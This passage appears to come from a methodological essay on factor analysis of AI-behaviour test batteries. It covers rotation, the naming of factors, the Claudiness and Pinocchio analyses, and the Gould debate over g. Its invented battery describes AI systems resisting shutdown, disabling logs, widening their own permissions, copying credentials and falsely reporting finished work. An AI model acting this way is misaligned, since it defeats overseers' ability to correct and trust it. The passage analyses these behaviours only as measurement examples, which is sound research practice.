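Rotation also changes the descriptions of individual systems. The system in the earlier example, which scores one standard deviation above average on the A tests and exactly average on the B tests, had estimated factor scores of .68 and .83 in the first form. Its scores are 1.07 and −.11 in the second form, and 1.03 and .11 in the third. The system has slightly less or slightly more than the average amount of the supposed drive to mislead people, depending on whether the analyst lets the factors correlate.

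### How analysts choose the axes

Most analysts still follow some version of Thurstone's rule, which he called simple structure. The analyst rotates the axes until every test has a loading near zero on at least one factor and few tests have sizeable loadings on two. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, quote his complaint that such a plausible idea met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

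Simple structure assumes that each cause affects only some of the behaviours in the battery. An analyst who finds it can fairly argue that it is not an accident. In any battery with two factors, turning the two axes separately is enough to produce one zero loading on each factor. The third form has six zeros, so four of them are a real feature of the correlations. But they may result from how somebody wrote the tests, because this battery has no tests that fall between its two groups. A test in which a system can falsify a log to avoid being shut down would probably load on both factors.

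Simple structure is also an odd assumption about goals. A system with the goal of continuing to run might resist a shutdown, disable a log, hide an error or flatter the person who can shut it down. Such a goal would affect nearly every test in the battery, and a rotation to simple structure would tend to split its effect across several factors.

Varimax, which the psychologist Henry Kaiser published in 1958, turns the idea into a formula. It keeps the factors uncorrelated and maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each factor, summed over the factors. In the first form, the squared loadings are all .36 on the first factor and all .16 on the second, so both variances are zero, the lowest possible value. In the second form, each factor has three squared loadings of .50 and three of .02. The variance is .058 per factor, and no other uncorrelated pair does better. A general factor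 with equal loadings adds nothing to the varimax total, so varimax tends to break such a factor up. When a paper uses varimax and then reports that it found no general factor, it has mostly reported a property of varimax. (Stephen Jay Gould later made this kind of freedom an argument against general intelligence.)

Quartimax, a rotation method closely related to varimax, can give the opposite answer. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to language-model evaluation, explains that varimax encourages each factor to load strongly on a small set of tasks, whereas quartimax encourages each task to load on as few factors as possible. On the invented battery, both lead to the second form. If the contrast had loadings of ±.2 instead of ±.4, varimax would still produce two group factors, with loadings of .57 and .28, but quartimax would keep the general factor. An analyst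 could then get "two goals" or "one goal" from the same data by changing one setting.

Oblimin and promax let the factors correlate. In its usual setting, oblimin penalises loadings on more than one factor, so it gives the third form, where no test loads on two factors. This assumes that causes are narrow but may occur together, like the two training stages in the earlier example, which seems more realistic for AI systems. *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2026) scores rotations on how well they achieve simple structure. On a classic set of 24 mental tests, varimax scored only .440 and fell outside the leading group. The paper attributes this to the tests reflecting four correlated factors (spatial, verbal, speed and memory), which uncorrelated axes might blur. That is plausible, but the score can only show which rotation gives the simplest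 structure.

The choice of rotation sometimes makes little difference. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) used oblimin to find three factors, roughly comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and reports that varimax gave very similar results. The findings therefore did not depend much on whether the factors were allowed to correlate. This agreement is not evidence against a general factor, because both methods look for simple structure.

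Principal components need no rotation, but the method still imposes structure on them. The second component is orthogonal to the first by construction, so a paper cannot infer two independent tendencies from the fact that the two components are uncorrelated. And if the first component has positive weights on every test, the second must have both positive and negative weights to be orthogonal to it, so a contrast between tests will appear whether or not the systems face any trade-off.

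The first component depends on the mix of tests. If the invented battery had five tests like those in group A and one like those in group B, the A tests would load .72 on the unrotated first factor and the B test would load .33. The "general" factor would then be close to the group A factor, even though the systems had not changed.

*Pressure Reveals Character* keeps only one component, so there is nothing to rotate. Whether there is one factor or several then depends on the rule for how many components to keep, and the answer can be fragile. *CogBattery* (2026) studied 54 language models using parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds what random data would produce. It kept two components, the second by a modest margin (2.22 against 1.82), but only one when it used just twelve key measures.

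Rotation also changes how factors correlate with other variables. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) used two varimax factors to summarise the recorded actions of 80 models carrying out tasks with tools. "Planful" models state what they will do next at almost every step, and "deliberate" models analyse what they have just observed before acting. Planfulness correlated with task success at .38 and deliberateness at .06, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness is the only trait that both improves over time and directly aids success. If the two sets of scores are uncorrelated, a 45° turn gives two factors that correlate with success at .31 and .23, so both seem to help. The two factors together predict success equally accurately before and after the turn, so their combined accuracy is safer to report than their separate correlations.

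### Whether the shape of the data can fix the axes

Correlations cannot determine the axes, but a table of scores contains more information than its correlations. Rohe and Zeng argue that varimax has been useful for so long because it uses this extra information.

We can plot each system as a point, using its scores on two factors as coordinates. If the factors are independent and each has a Gaussian, or normal, distribution, the density of points is proportional to exp(−(f₁² + f₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre. The cloud is therefore round and looks the same however we turn the axes. By a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, independent variables produce a round cloud only if they are Gaussian. If most systems instead score near zero on both factors and a few have extreme scores on one or the other, the points form a cross whose arms show where the axes belong. Thurstone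 looked for such "radial streaks" in his diagrams and was wary of interpreting a plot without them.

Rohe and Zeng express the condition in terms of kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a variable's deviations from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3, and heavier tails generally raise it. If two independent factors each have a kurtosis of 9, an equal mixture of them has a kurtosis of only 6. Varimax applied to the scores finds the axes with the largest fourth powers, so it recovers the original factors. If both factors are Gaussian, every mixture also has a kurtosis of 3, so kurtosis can't distinguish the original factors from their mixtures. Independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals, relies on the same principle and can also use distributions with a kurtosis below 3.

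For varimax, Rohe and Zeng require the factors to be independent of one another and to have a kurtosis above 3. They prove that a variable's kurtosis is above 3 whenever the variable is exactly zero in more than five-sixths of cases, but not all. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) makes the same two assumptions and mentions a long-standing controversy over what varimax means.

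For AI models, high kurtosis would mean that each supposed goal is rare, or at least very strong in a few systems and weak in the rest. If one system in ten has the goal and the others lack it, the kurtosis is 8.1. If half of them have it, the kurtosis is 1, and varimax finds the wrong factors. Two independent traits, each present in half the systems, place the systems at the four corners of a square. Varimax favours the axes along which the fourth powers are largest, which here are the diagonals. It therefore returns a general factor, which separates systems with both traits from systems with neither, and a contrast, which separates the two kinds of system with only one trait, even though the traits have separate causes. Independent component analysis could recover the two traits, given enough systems.

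Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, and it excludes the third form of the invented battery from the start. Independence is also doubtful for AI models, because developers choose training methods in combination. The argument from non-Gaussian factors can't settle whether two tendencies are separate or related, because it requires the analyst to assume that they are unrelated.

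A battery study may also have too few systems. It might have 24 models, whereas Rohe and Zeng's example has 300,000 newspaper articles. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, show that the number of observations must grow roughly with the square of the number of factors. The number they can prove sufficient rises further as the kurtosis approaches 3. Their results are for very large samples, so we can't use them to tell whether 24 models are enough for two factors. By a rougher calculation, they may not be. Even with Gaussian scores, the usual estimate of kurtosis from 24 systems has a standard error of about .9. If one system in ten has some trait, we would expect two or three of the 24 to have it. The axis would then depend entirely on those two or three, which might be successive versions of the same model.

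Which table the analyst rotates also matters. Kaiser's varimax, which Zhao and colleagues use, works on the loadings rather than the systems' scores. The tests are then the cases, so the assumptions about independence and kurtosis apply to how the loadings vary across tests. In a designed battery, that variation depends largely on which tests the designer included.

Even if all these conditions hold and the data fix the axes, an axis need not represent a goal. In Rohe and Zeng's example, the axes describe newspaper articles by the words they contain, and articles don't have goals. With AI systems, an identified axis might reflect a rare training stage, a software fault that affected a few models' tests, or the descent of three models from a common ancestor. Finding such an axis would still be useful because it gives researchers a definite place to start looking for a common cause. But whether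 the factor is a goal depends on what a system does when its usual means stop working, which the shape of a scatter plot can't show.

### Testing a claim against the rotations

A researcher who wants to interpret a factor should report at least the unrotated solution, one rotation with uncorrelated factors and one with correlated factors. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024), a study of 35 models, similarly checked its principal component results by repeating the analysis as a factor analysis with promax rotation, and also by repeating it without the models made by continuing to train an existing one.

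The next step is to go through the paper's sentences about the factors and see which of them are true in every rotation.

| Statement about the invented battery | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| Systems that show more of one behaviour tend to show more of the others | All three forms |
| Behaviours in the same group go together more closely than behaviours in different groups | All three forms |
| The factors account for 52 per cent of each test's variance | All three forms |
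| One factor accounts for 36 per cent of every test's variance | First form only |
| The tendency behind resisting shutdown has no effect on hiding errors | Third form only |

The statements that hold after rotation are fairly modest, and none of them gives the number of goals. The others may still be true, but they need support from outside the factor analysis.

Refitting the model with each family of systems left out in turn can show whether a factor is mainly a difference between developers. Suppose half the systems in the invented battery come from a developer whose systems average .4 of a standard deviation above the mean on every A test and .4 below it on every B test, and the other half come from a developer with the reverse pattern. Within either developer's systems, all fifteen correlations are then .36/.84, or .43, and a single factor reproduces them exactly. The contrast between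 A and B tests therefore disappears when the analyst leaves out either developer. Before comparing the loadings from two refits, the analyst should rotate them to the closest match, because an arbitrary rotation of the axes may otherwise look like instability.

*CogBattery* repeated its analysis on the average scores of 23 model families and again kept two dimensions, which supports that number. Zhao and colleagues tested whether their factors depend on the tasks by refitting their model with each of twelve kinds of task left out. The least stable factor was "absolutist", one of the language factors. They also report that almost every OpenAI model scores below zero on planfulness, so a refit without OpenAI's models would be well worth doing.

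Finally, the researcher can fix the axes before seeing the results. Cai and colleagues do this with *anchor benchmarks*, each of which they assume measures only one ability. They note that researchers usually choose anchors from knowledge of the subject or from earlier exploratory rotations. Anchors chosen from an earlier rotation bring back whatever that rotation assumed. In the invented battery, a researcher could declare in advance that A1, resisting shutdown, reflects only the first factor and B1, false reports of finished work, only the second. This fixes both axes, up to their signs, and leads to the third form. The remaining four cross-loadings were free to take any value, so finding them at zero is some evidence for that form.

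A stronger check is to predict how a new test will correlate with the old ones. A researcher who believes in one general drive, and thinks that copying credentials expresses it as strongly as the other tests do and is equally related to both groups, should predict a correlation of .36 with each of the six old tests. A colleague who believes in a separate tendency to interfere with controls, and counts copying credentials as another case of it, should predict .52 with the A tests and .20 with the B tests. They have to write down their predictions before seeing the result, because either of them could find a rotation to fit it afterwards.

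## Naming the factor

Once the analyst has chosen the axes, each factor is a column of loadings, and no calculation can name it. The analyst reads the descriptions of the tests with the largest loadings and looks for a theme to use as a label, which most readers will remember after they have forgotten the loadings.

When group A of the invented battery is analysed alone, its three tests have equal loadings of .72. At least three names fit them.

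| Test | "Self-preservation" | "Finishing the task" | "Poor grasp of permissions" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting a shutdown instruction | Shutdown would end the system | Shutdown would leave the job unfinished | The system doesn't realise that this person may stop it |
| Switching off a logging tool | The logs might give somebody a reason to shut it down | Logging slows the job | The system doesn't realise that the tool is off limits |
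| Widening its own permissions | A system with more access is harder to stop | The job needs files that the system can't open | The system doesn't realise that it needs approval |

The factor's name is not part of the factor model, so the loadings are the same under each name. The practical consequences still differ a great deal. Self-preservation and finishing the task are goals, whereas a poor grasp of permissions is a gap in knowledge, which a developer might close by writing clearer instructions.

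The wording of the tests also biases the analyst's choice of name. "Resisting" a shutdown suggests a purpose. If the test's designer had called the same behaviour "continuing to work after a message to stop", fewer people would think of self-preservation.

### Names for metal boxes and random numbers

J. Scott Armstrong's *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis* (1967) shows how easily this process goes wrong by applying it to data whose origin he knows. Armstrong invents an operations researcher called Tom Swift, whose company has received 63 rectangular metal boxes. Swift knows some factor analysis but no geometry, metallurgy or economics. His staff measure eleven things about each box. Six of them, such as volume and weight, can be calculated by addition and multiplication from the other five, which are thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound.

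Swift runs a principal component analysis, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, and rotates the components while keeping them uncorrelated. The three resulting components capture 90.7 per cent of the variance. He names them "compactness", "intensity" and "shortness". Compactness, which he has trouble naming, combines thickness, volume, surface area, width, weight and edge length. Intensity combines density with cost per pound.

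Swift named the component "shortness" because length had a loading of −.95, so boxes with high scores were short. The sign of a component is arbitrary, and if the software had reversed it, Swift would presumably have called the component "length". A factor in AI behaviour can likewise be named "resistance to control" or "acceptance of control" depending on the sign the software assigns, although only the first name sounds like a hidden drive.

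When Swift adds nine physical properties, such as hardness and melting point, he gets five components and names them "impressiveness", "cohesiveness", "intensity", "transference" and "length". Some published names are about as strange. Armstrong cites a 1949 study in which the psychologist Raymond Cattell analysed 72 variables for 69 national cultures and obtained factors including "bourgeois philistinism".

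In the fullest reply, *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, Preacher and MacCallum (2003) argue that Armstrong had shown only what happens when someone does factor analysis badly. Swift used components where he needed factors, chose how many to keep by a poor rule, and forced them to be uncorrelated even though Armstrong's way of generating the boxes made thickness, width and length correlate. He also ignored every loading below .7, had only one measure of cost, and included measures such as volume that are products of the basic dimensions, although the factor model allows only sums. Preacher and MacCallum repaired the analysis using a reconstruction of the data and obtained four correlated factors that were easy to name: thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost per pound.

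They are right about the methods, and an analyst who follows their advice will produce fewer factors like "impressiveness". But they knew what the boxes were. They chose four factors over five partly because four were easier to interpret, and they could check the result against the dimensions Armstrong had used. Nobody knows the underlying dimensions of a battery of AI behaviour, so its factors can't be checked this way. Even the repaired analysis leaves density and cost per pound on one factor, probably because Armstrong's nine metals included gold, the densest and by far the most expensive of them. A researcher who called that factor "intensity" and looked for its cause in the nature of metals would be mistaking a feature of this sample for a property of metals in general.

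The following year, Armstrong used data with no underlying structure. In *On the interpretation of factor analysis*, Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) analyse random numbers from a published table, which they at first present as 50 employees' ratings of their supervisors on 20 traits. They attached the trait words to the columns before the analysis and ran it only once. It yielded nine components, which captured 71 per cent of the variance. One component combined "warm", "active", "enthusiastic" and "ambitious", with loadings from .72 down to .55, and they named it "social leadership". Another had positive loadings for "formal" and negative ones for "fair" and "humble", and they named it "social distance". They found the naming rather easy and could recall published studies that supported their results.

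Swift's rule keeps every component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, which helps to explain this result. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always average 1, so some must exceed 1 unless every correlation is zero, and in a small sample that never happens. If 24 AI systems took six unrelated tests, the largest of the fifteen correlations would typically be about .4 in size. The rule would therefore keep some components even though the tests had nothing in common. Rotation then makes a few loadings on each component stand out, and a reader who knows what the words mean supplies the theme.

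Armstrong and Soelberg also surveyed 46 factor-analytic studies from six journals. Thirty gave no measure of the factors' reliability, and 21 gave no measure of either reliability or validity. They thought some of the published results were no more impressive than their own random numbers.

### What a name leaves unexplained

Psychologists call the underlying mistake the *nominalistic fallacy*. *Causation Issues in Structural Equation Modeling Research* (Bullock, Harlow and Mulaik, 1994) describes this fallacy, citing Norman Cliff's 1983 critique of causal modelling, as forgetting that people may name something without understanding it. *Applications of Covariance Structure Modeling in Psychology* (Breckler, 1990) also uses the term to cover reification.

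Reifying a variable and believing that a named factor is an understood one are separate mistakes, and Revelle (2012) lists them as such in *Psychology 454*, a set of slides adapted from a textbook by Rex Kline. Someone can accept that a factor is only a summary and still feel that "self-preservation" explains the behaviours it summarises. The name doesn't explain them if the only evidence that a system is high in self-preservation is that it resists shutdown, disables logs and widens its permissions. In that case, the explanation amounts to the claim that the system does these things because it is the sort of system that does them. Someone can also be right that there is one thing behind group A but wrong about what it is.

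Adding a test or two doesn't remove the danger. Bullock and colleagues report Cliff's view that an unobserved variable is still ambiguous when three or four tests each correlate .7 with it. By that standard, Group A, with three loadings of .72, is ambiguous too.

Names also mislead when researchers compare studies. The *jingle fallacy* is the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. *Pressure Reveals Character* and *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* both use a first component to summarise what they call alignment, but they used different batteries. Researchers would have to give both batteries to the same models to find out whether the two components rank those models similarly.

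The *jangle fallacy* is the assumption that two things differ because their names differ. Kearns found a dominant factor in scores on reasoning benchmarks, and this factor seemed to reflect model size. Other researchers call the dominant component of benchmark scores "general capability". A reader might count these as two separate discoveries, although they could be largely the same.

### An ability profile, or Claude

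The research organisation Epoch AI published a case in which a component's name changed as soon as a second person looked at it. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. The author included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar cases.

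The first component captures about half of the variance. Its largest weights are all positive and fairly even, from .30 for GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and .29 for Aider Polyglot (programming) down to .19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics). The author calls it "general capability". The second component has both positive and negative weights.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight on second component |
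|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | .42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer desktop | .37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer desktop | .35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | .33 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from images | −.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −.26 |

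The author first interpreted the component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" (In agentic tasks, a model takes a series of actions by itself.) Then a colleague saw the results and said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, and the five that scored lowest were all made by OpenAI.

The author started from the weights on the tests, while the colleague's name, "Claudiness", fits the list of models. Both readings describe the same component. Anyone who names a factor should check both the weights and the list of models, because an apparent theme in the tests may be a difference between two companies. "Claudiness" also has the advantage that nobody will mistake it for something the models want.

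Either name could still be too strong. In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline significant and the remaining ones were consistent with noise. Filling gaps from the most similar cases may also have strengthened the pattern, if those cases often came from the same developer. "Bad at math" also overstates what the negative weight means. Because the two components are orthogonal, a model with a high score on the second does worse at mathematics than its general level would suggest, but it may still do well.

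The author then describes two possible worlds that would explain why one component accounts for so much. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving each takes unrelated work. The scores still rise together because customers want all the abilities, so developers do all the work. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The history of AI has examples of each. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, as in the contingent world, while early large language models trained on general web text overtook specialised systems at many language tasks, as in the deep world.

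The author counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. The author thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though such training might still generalise well. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no model had trained for. If scores on it rose with general capability, that would support the deep world, but outsiders can't tell which benchmarks are unusual because they don't know what the models saw in training.

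In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of .73 between pairs of benchmarks, and warned that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. The factor named "general capability" therefore also reflects, in part, the difference between old and new models.

People could accept the name "general capability" whether or not one thing in the system produces all the behaviours. A name such as "drive for self-preservation" implies that one thing does, so anyone who gives a factor that name has answered the question without collecting any evidence on it.

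### The Pinocchio dimension

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave their component a far more colourful name and, unusually, tested it. They gave 50 language models 45 psychological questionnaires written for humans, covering personality, empathy, emotion, values and well-being. Each request contained one statement and its response scale, and the model replied with a number.

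They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component captured 47.1 per cent of the variance, and the next captured 12.0 per cent. Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with the first component at more than .50 in absolute value, although the questionnaires were supposed to measure quite different things.

They called it the "Pinocchio dimension", which recalls the puppet who wanted to be a real boy, because models differ in how readily they agree with statements that attribute experiences to them, such as feelings and bodily sensations. Unlike Claudiness, it does not simply separate models by developer. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.34, while GPT-5.4, from the same company, scored 1.42. Two Gemini 2.5 models from Google scored 5.52 and −7.54.

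The first evidence for the name came from the wording of 1,324 questionnaire items. Plisiecki and colleagues used a statistical model of word meanings to predict how strongly each item correlated with the component. Items with words for bodily symptoms and distress, such as dizziness and grief, tended to have higher correlations, and items with words about organisations and catering tended to have lower ones. However, the wording explained only about 7 per cent of the variation between items, and the model was tested on the same items it was fitted to.

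They next asked the models to answer as a typical human. If models disagree about an item because some won't claim an experience, the disagreement should shrink under this instruction, since any model can describe what people usually feel. They built a score from the items on which disagreement shrank, giving more weight to those where it shrank more. The score correlated at .864 with the component.

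That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because both scores come from the same set of neutral answers, so some of the agreement is built in. The score is also a weighted average of the numbers the models gave, so a habit of choosing high numbers could raise it whatever the items were about. Such a habit can't fully explain the component, because some items, including ones about loneliness and impulsivity, correlated negatively with it.

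In the best test, three psychology-student interns who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, without seeing any model's answers. Plisiecki and colleagues could compare the ratings with each item's correlation with the component for 289 of the items. The table also gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters that is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

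| Rated property of the item | Correlation with the item's link to the component | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Inner-life content | .225 | .645 |
| Observable behaviour | −.227 | .677 |
| Beliefs and judgments | −.052 | .481 |
| Dependence on the human world | −.031 | .098 |
| Valence (how positive the content is) | −.316 | .781 |
| Social desirability | −.385 | .726 |

In a regression on all six ratings, inner-life content kept a positive coefficient (.233), as the name predicts. Social desirability had a negative coefficient of larger size (−.406), and the intervals for the other four properties included zero. So models that score high on the component tend to agree both with statements about inner experience and with statements that make the respondent look bad. "Willingness to give unflattering answers" would be at least as good a name. The raters also hardly agreed on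 which items depend on specifically human circumstances, so the study could not properly test the rival explanation that models that score low are declining to claim a human life rather than an inner one.

Together, the six ratings explained 22.1 per cent of the variance in the items' correlations with the component (after a standard transformation). This figure describes differences between items, not between models. Much of the remaining variance may be noise. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore call their interpretation partial, and add that a model's agreement with a statement about experience doesn't show that it has the experience. The name passed one test and did worse than a rival on another, but less is known about most other named factors.

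### Testing a name before using it

A researcher who favours one name for a factor should first list the alternatives, including at least one goal, one habit, one gap in ability or knowledge, and one feature of the sample, such as the developer or the release date. For group A, the list might include self-preservation, finishing the task, a habit of interfering with controls, a poor grasp of permissions, and a sample made up mostly of one company's models.

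Next, people who don't know which name the researcher prefers should label the factor. They should work from neutral descriptions of the tests, or preferably from transcripts, because the test titles already contain somebody's interpretation. Some of them should instead get the list of high-scoring and low-scoring systems, since such a list supported the name "Claudiness". If the labels differ widely, the researcher probably imagined the theme. Agreement is weaker evidence that the theme is real, because people who share a vocabulary will often choose the same wrong name.

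A random-data control shows how strongly ease of naming supports an interpretation of a factor. The researcher generates random scores for the same number of systems and tests, analyses them in the same way, and repeats this many times to see how large a component arises by chance. Armstrong and Soelberg recommended this method for samples too small to split in half, as most samples of a few dozen AI systems are. The researcher should also mix a few of the random factors with the real ones before asking people to label them. If people name the random factors just as readily and agree on them just as well, their labels for the real factor do not support any interpretation of it.

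As with rival rotations, the most informative step is to predict the results of tests that nobody has run yet. Armstrong wanted researchers to say which factors they expected before analysing their data. Competing names make this easier because each implies a different pattern. Suppose a new test reflects the named tendency either as strongly as the old tests do or not at all.

| New test | Self-preservation | Finishing the task | Poor grasp of permissions | Habit of interfering with controls |
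|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown after the task is complete | .72 | 0 | .72 | .72 |
| Exceeding a spending limit that blocks the task | 0 | .72 | .72 | .72 |
| Mistakes in a quiz on what its instructions allow | 0 | 0 | .72 | 0 |

These three tests distinguish between all four names, which the original battery could not do. Real loadings will fall between 0 and .72. The quiz also needs a comparison quiz on an unrelated subject, because weaker models make more mistakes on any quiz.

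Having few systems also makes the predictions harder to test. The researcher should correlate each new test with the total for group A, which is less noisy than any single test. A loading of .72 implies a correlation of .63 with that total. With 24 systems, the observed correlation would usually lie between about .30 and .82, compared with −.40 to .40 if the true correlation were zero. These ranges overlap, so one new test will often fail to distinguish between two names, and the researcher should write several for each pair.

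Until such a test has distinguished between the names, the factor should have a neutral label. "Component 2" is safe but hard to remember. "Shutdown, logging and permissions factor" is clumsy, but it lists what the researcher measured without implying why the systems do it. The label should appear in the abstract and charts, which are the parts other people quote, as well as in the methods section.

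## What the dispute over general intelligence teaches about treating factors as things

Spearman gave his factor a neutral label, g. He later suggested what g might be, and psychologists have argued ever since about whether it is a real thing. Both sides made mistakes that people who study AI systems could easily repeat.

### From school marks to mental energy

In 1904 Spearman compared pupils' results on six measures and found that every pair correlated positively. Classics and French correlated at .83, and even a test of telling musical pitches apart correlated at .66 with classics. Psychologists have since found this pattern, which they call the positive manifold, in nearly every battery of mental tests. Spearman explained the pattern by proposing that each test reflects one general factor, g, and one factor specific to that test.

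This theory made a testable prediction. If two tests share nothing but g, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Any four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the two correlations in each split should give the same answer all three times, because each answer is the product of the same four loadings. For classics, French, English and mathematics, the answers are .83 × .64 = .53, .78 × .67 = .52 and .70 × .67 = .47, which are fairly close. The prediction fails badly for the invented battery, where two A tests and two B tests give .52 × .52 = .27 for one split and .20 × .20 = .04 for each of the other two.

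Other psychologists' data did not fit Spearman's theory either. Cyril Burt found tests that correlated far more highly than g alone could explain, and by 1927 Spearman had reluctantly accepted that some factors affect groups of tests. He retreated to the weaker claim that every test of ability reflects g to some extent, and said the positive correlations proved it. No set of positively correlated tests could refute this claim, because the first principal component of any such set has positive weights on every test, whatever produced the correlations.

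In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman proposed that g reflects a "mental energy" that flows through the whole brain and drives separate "engines" for particular tasks. He defined g itself as a magnitude, not a concrete thing. But mental energy was a hypothesis about a cause inside each person, and the correlations between school subjects gave him no evidence about such energy.

In 1938 Thurstone gave people 56 tests and rotated the factors to simple structure, which left seven "primary mental abilities", such as memory, verbal comprehension and spatial ability, with no general factor (g) above them. Other researchers then showed that a theory with g could account for his data just as well. Thurstone later allowed the abilities to correlate, which made it possible to extract g as a higher-order factor.

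### Gould's argument

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould turned this history into an accusation in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). Much of the book is about attempts to rank races and classes by skull size and test scores, but one long chapter deals with factor analysis and accuses its founders of reifying g. The argument can be set out as four premises:

1. The case for g as a real property of people rests on factor analysis.
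2. A positive correlation between tests does not reveal its own cause.
3. An analyst can rotate the axes so that g disappears, and the new factors fit the data equally well.
4. A real property of people would not disappear when an analyst changed the axes.

Gould concluded that g is an artefact of a mathematical choice.

The second premise is true. Gould illustrated it with his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies, which all rise over time and so correlate strongly. This is a poor analogy for Spearman's data, because he compared pupils with one another, not one year with the next. The analogy suits AI systems much better, because newer models tend to outscore older ones on almost every benchmark.

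The third premise is also true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Gould wanted. Rotation can remove g from the list of factors, but the positive correlations that led Spearman to posit g remain and still need an explanation.

The fourth premise confuses a description with the thing described. If a mapmaker turns the grid on a map, every town gets a new grid reference, but no town moves. When two sets of factors, one with a general factor and one without, fit the same data, the data do not show whether there is a single cause. Gould's first three premises therefore support only the conclusion that factor analysis alone gives no good reason to believe in g.

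Gould applied his standard to both sides. According to *The Real Error of Cyril Burt*, an online summary of the chapter, he objected that Thurstone had no new test data to support his axes, only a prior belief that the tests measure something real. Treating seven abilities as things is no improvement on treating one that way. The chapter ends with John Stuart Mill's warning against believing that "whatever received a name must be an entity or being".

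### The replies

Gould's opponents mostly attacked the first premise. The argument had started before his book appeared, when he reviewed a book by the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen. Hans Eysenck, another psychologist who defended g, wrote to The New York Review of Books that Gould was correct about rotation but had ignored the experimental and applied evidence for a strong general factor. This is the right kind of reply, because outside evidence could justify preferring one set of axes even though the correlations fit them all equally well.

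Jensen (1982), in *The Debunking of Scientific Fossils and Straw Persons*, called Gould's book an example of its own thesis that ideology distorts supposedly objective science. Quillette's *The Mismeasurements of Stephen Jay Gould* (2019), itself a partisan attack on Gould, summarises another of Jensen's complaints, that Gould had refuted positions no intelligence researcher held. The complaint is largely fair as a defence of Jensen, who treated g as a source of differences between people, not as an ingredient of anyone's mind, and spent much of his career looking for evidence of it outside the tests. It is less convincing as a defence of Spearman, who did infer an energy in the brain from a table of correlations.

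The psychologist John Carroll, who had reanalysed more than 460 sets of data on mental abilities, replied in 1995 that Gould had misunderstood factor analysis. He explicitly declined to endorse *The Bell Curve* (1994), the book on intelligence and American society that had revived the quarrel. Carroll's own analyses produced a hierarchy, in which narrow abilities correlate and form broad ones, and the broad ones correlate and form g. So g appears whenever analysts let the other factors correlate, not only under Spearman's choice of axes.

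Carroll's results rebut the suggestion that rotation eliminates g, but not the charge of reification, because a higher-order factor only restates the correlations between the factors below it. Gould knew that g could reappear as a higher-order factor and thought it was then too weak to matter much. But a cause can be weak, so the size of g doesn't settle whether it is a cause.

Gould also stressed that a reified g would be a thing inside the head. His opponents could reply that many real properties have no particular location. A car engine's power, for example, depends on its cylinders, fuel and valves together and isn't located in any one of them. Kevin Korb continued the philosophical side of the dispute in *Stephen Jay Gould on intelligence* (1994), which cites the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's book on how scientists measure capacities. Cartwright holds that capacities, such as aspirin's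 capacity to relieve headaches, are real and that statistics can help to measure them. But she insists that statistics yield causal conclusions only if the researcher already has some causal knowledge, which a correlation matrix does not provide.

Some of the quarrel was about the harm that testing had done. The microbiologist Davis (1983), in a hostile account of the book and its reception, quotes a reviewer who blamed "the false reification of intelligence" for restricting or ruining perhaps millions of lives. Testing may well have done great harm, but such harm doesn't require reification. A school can turn a child away because of a total score that everyone involved knows is only a total. The harm also doesn't show that g is unreal.

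Gould's point about inference still holds despite these replies. The number of causes cannot be determined from positive correlations or from a general factor extracted from them, and the choice of axes needs support from elsewhere. Spearman's mental energy needed independent evidence, which was never found. But Gould was wrong to conclude from the weakness of this inference that there was nothing to infer.

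### The same correlations without a single cause

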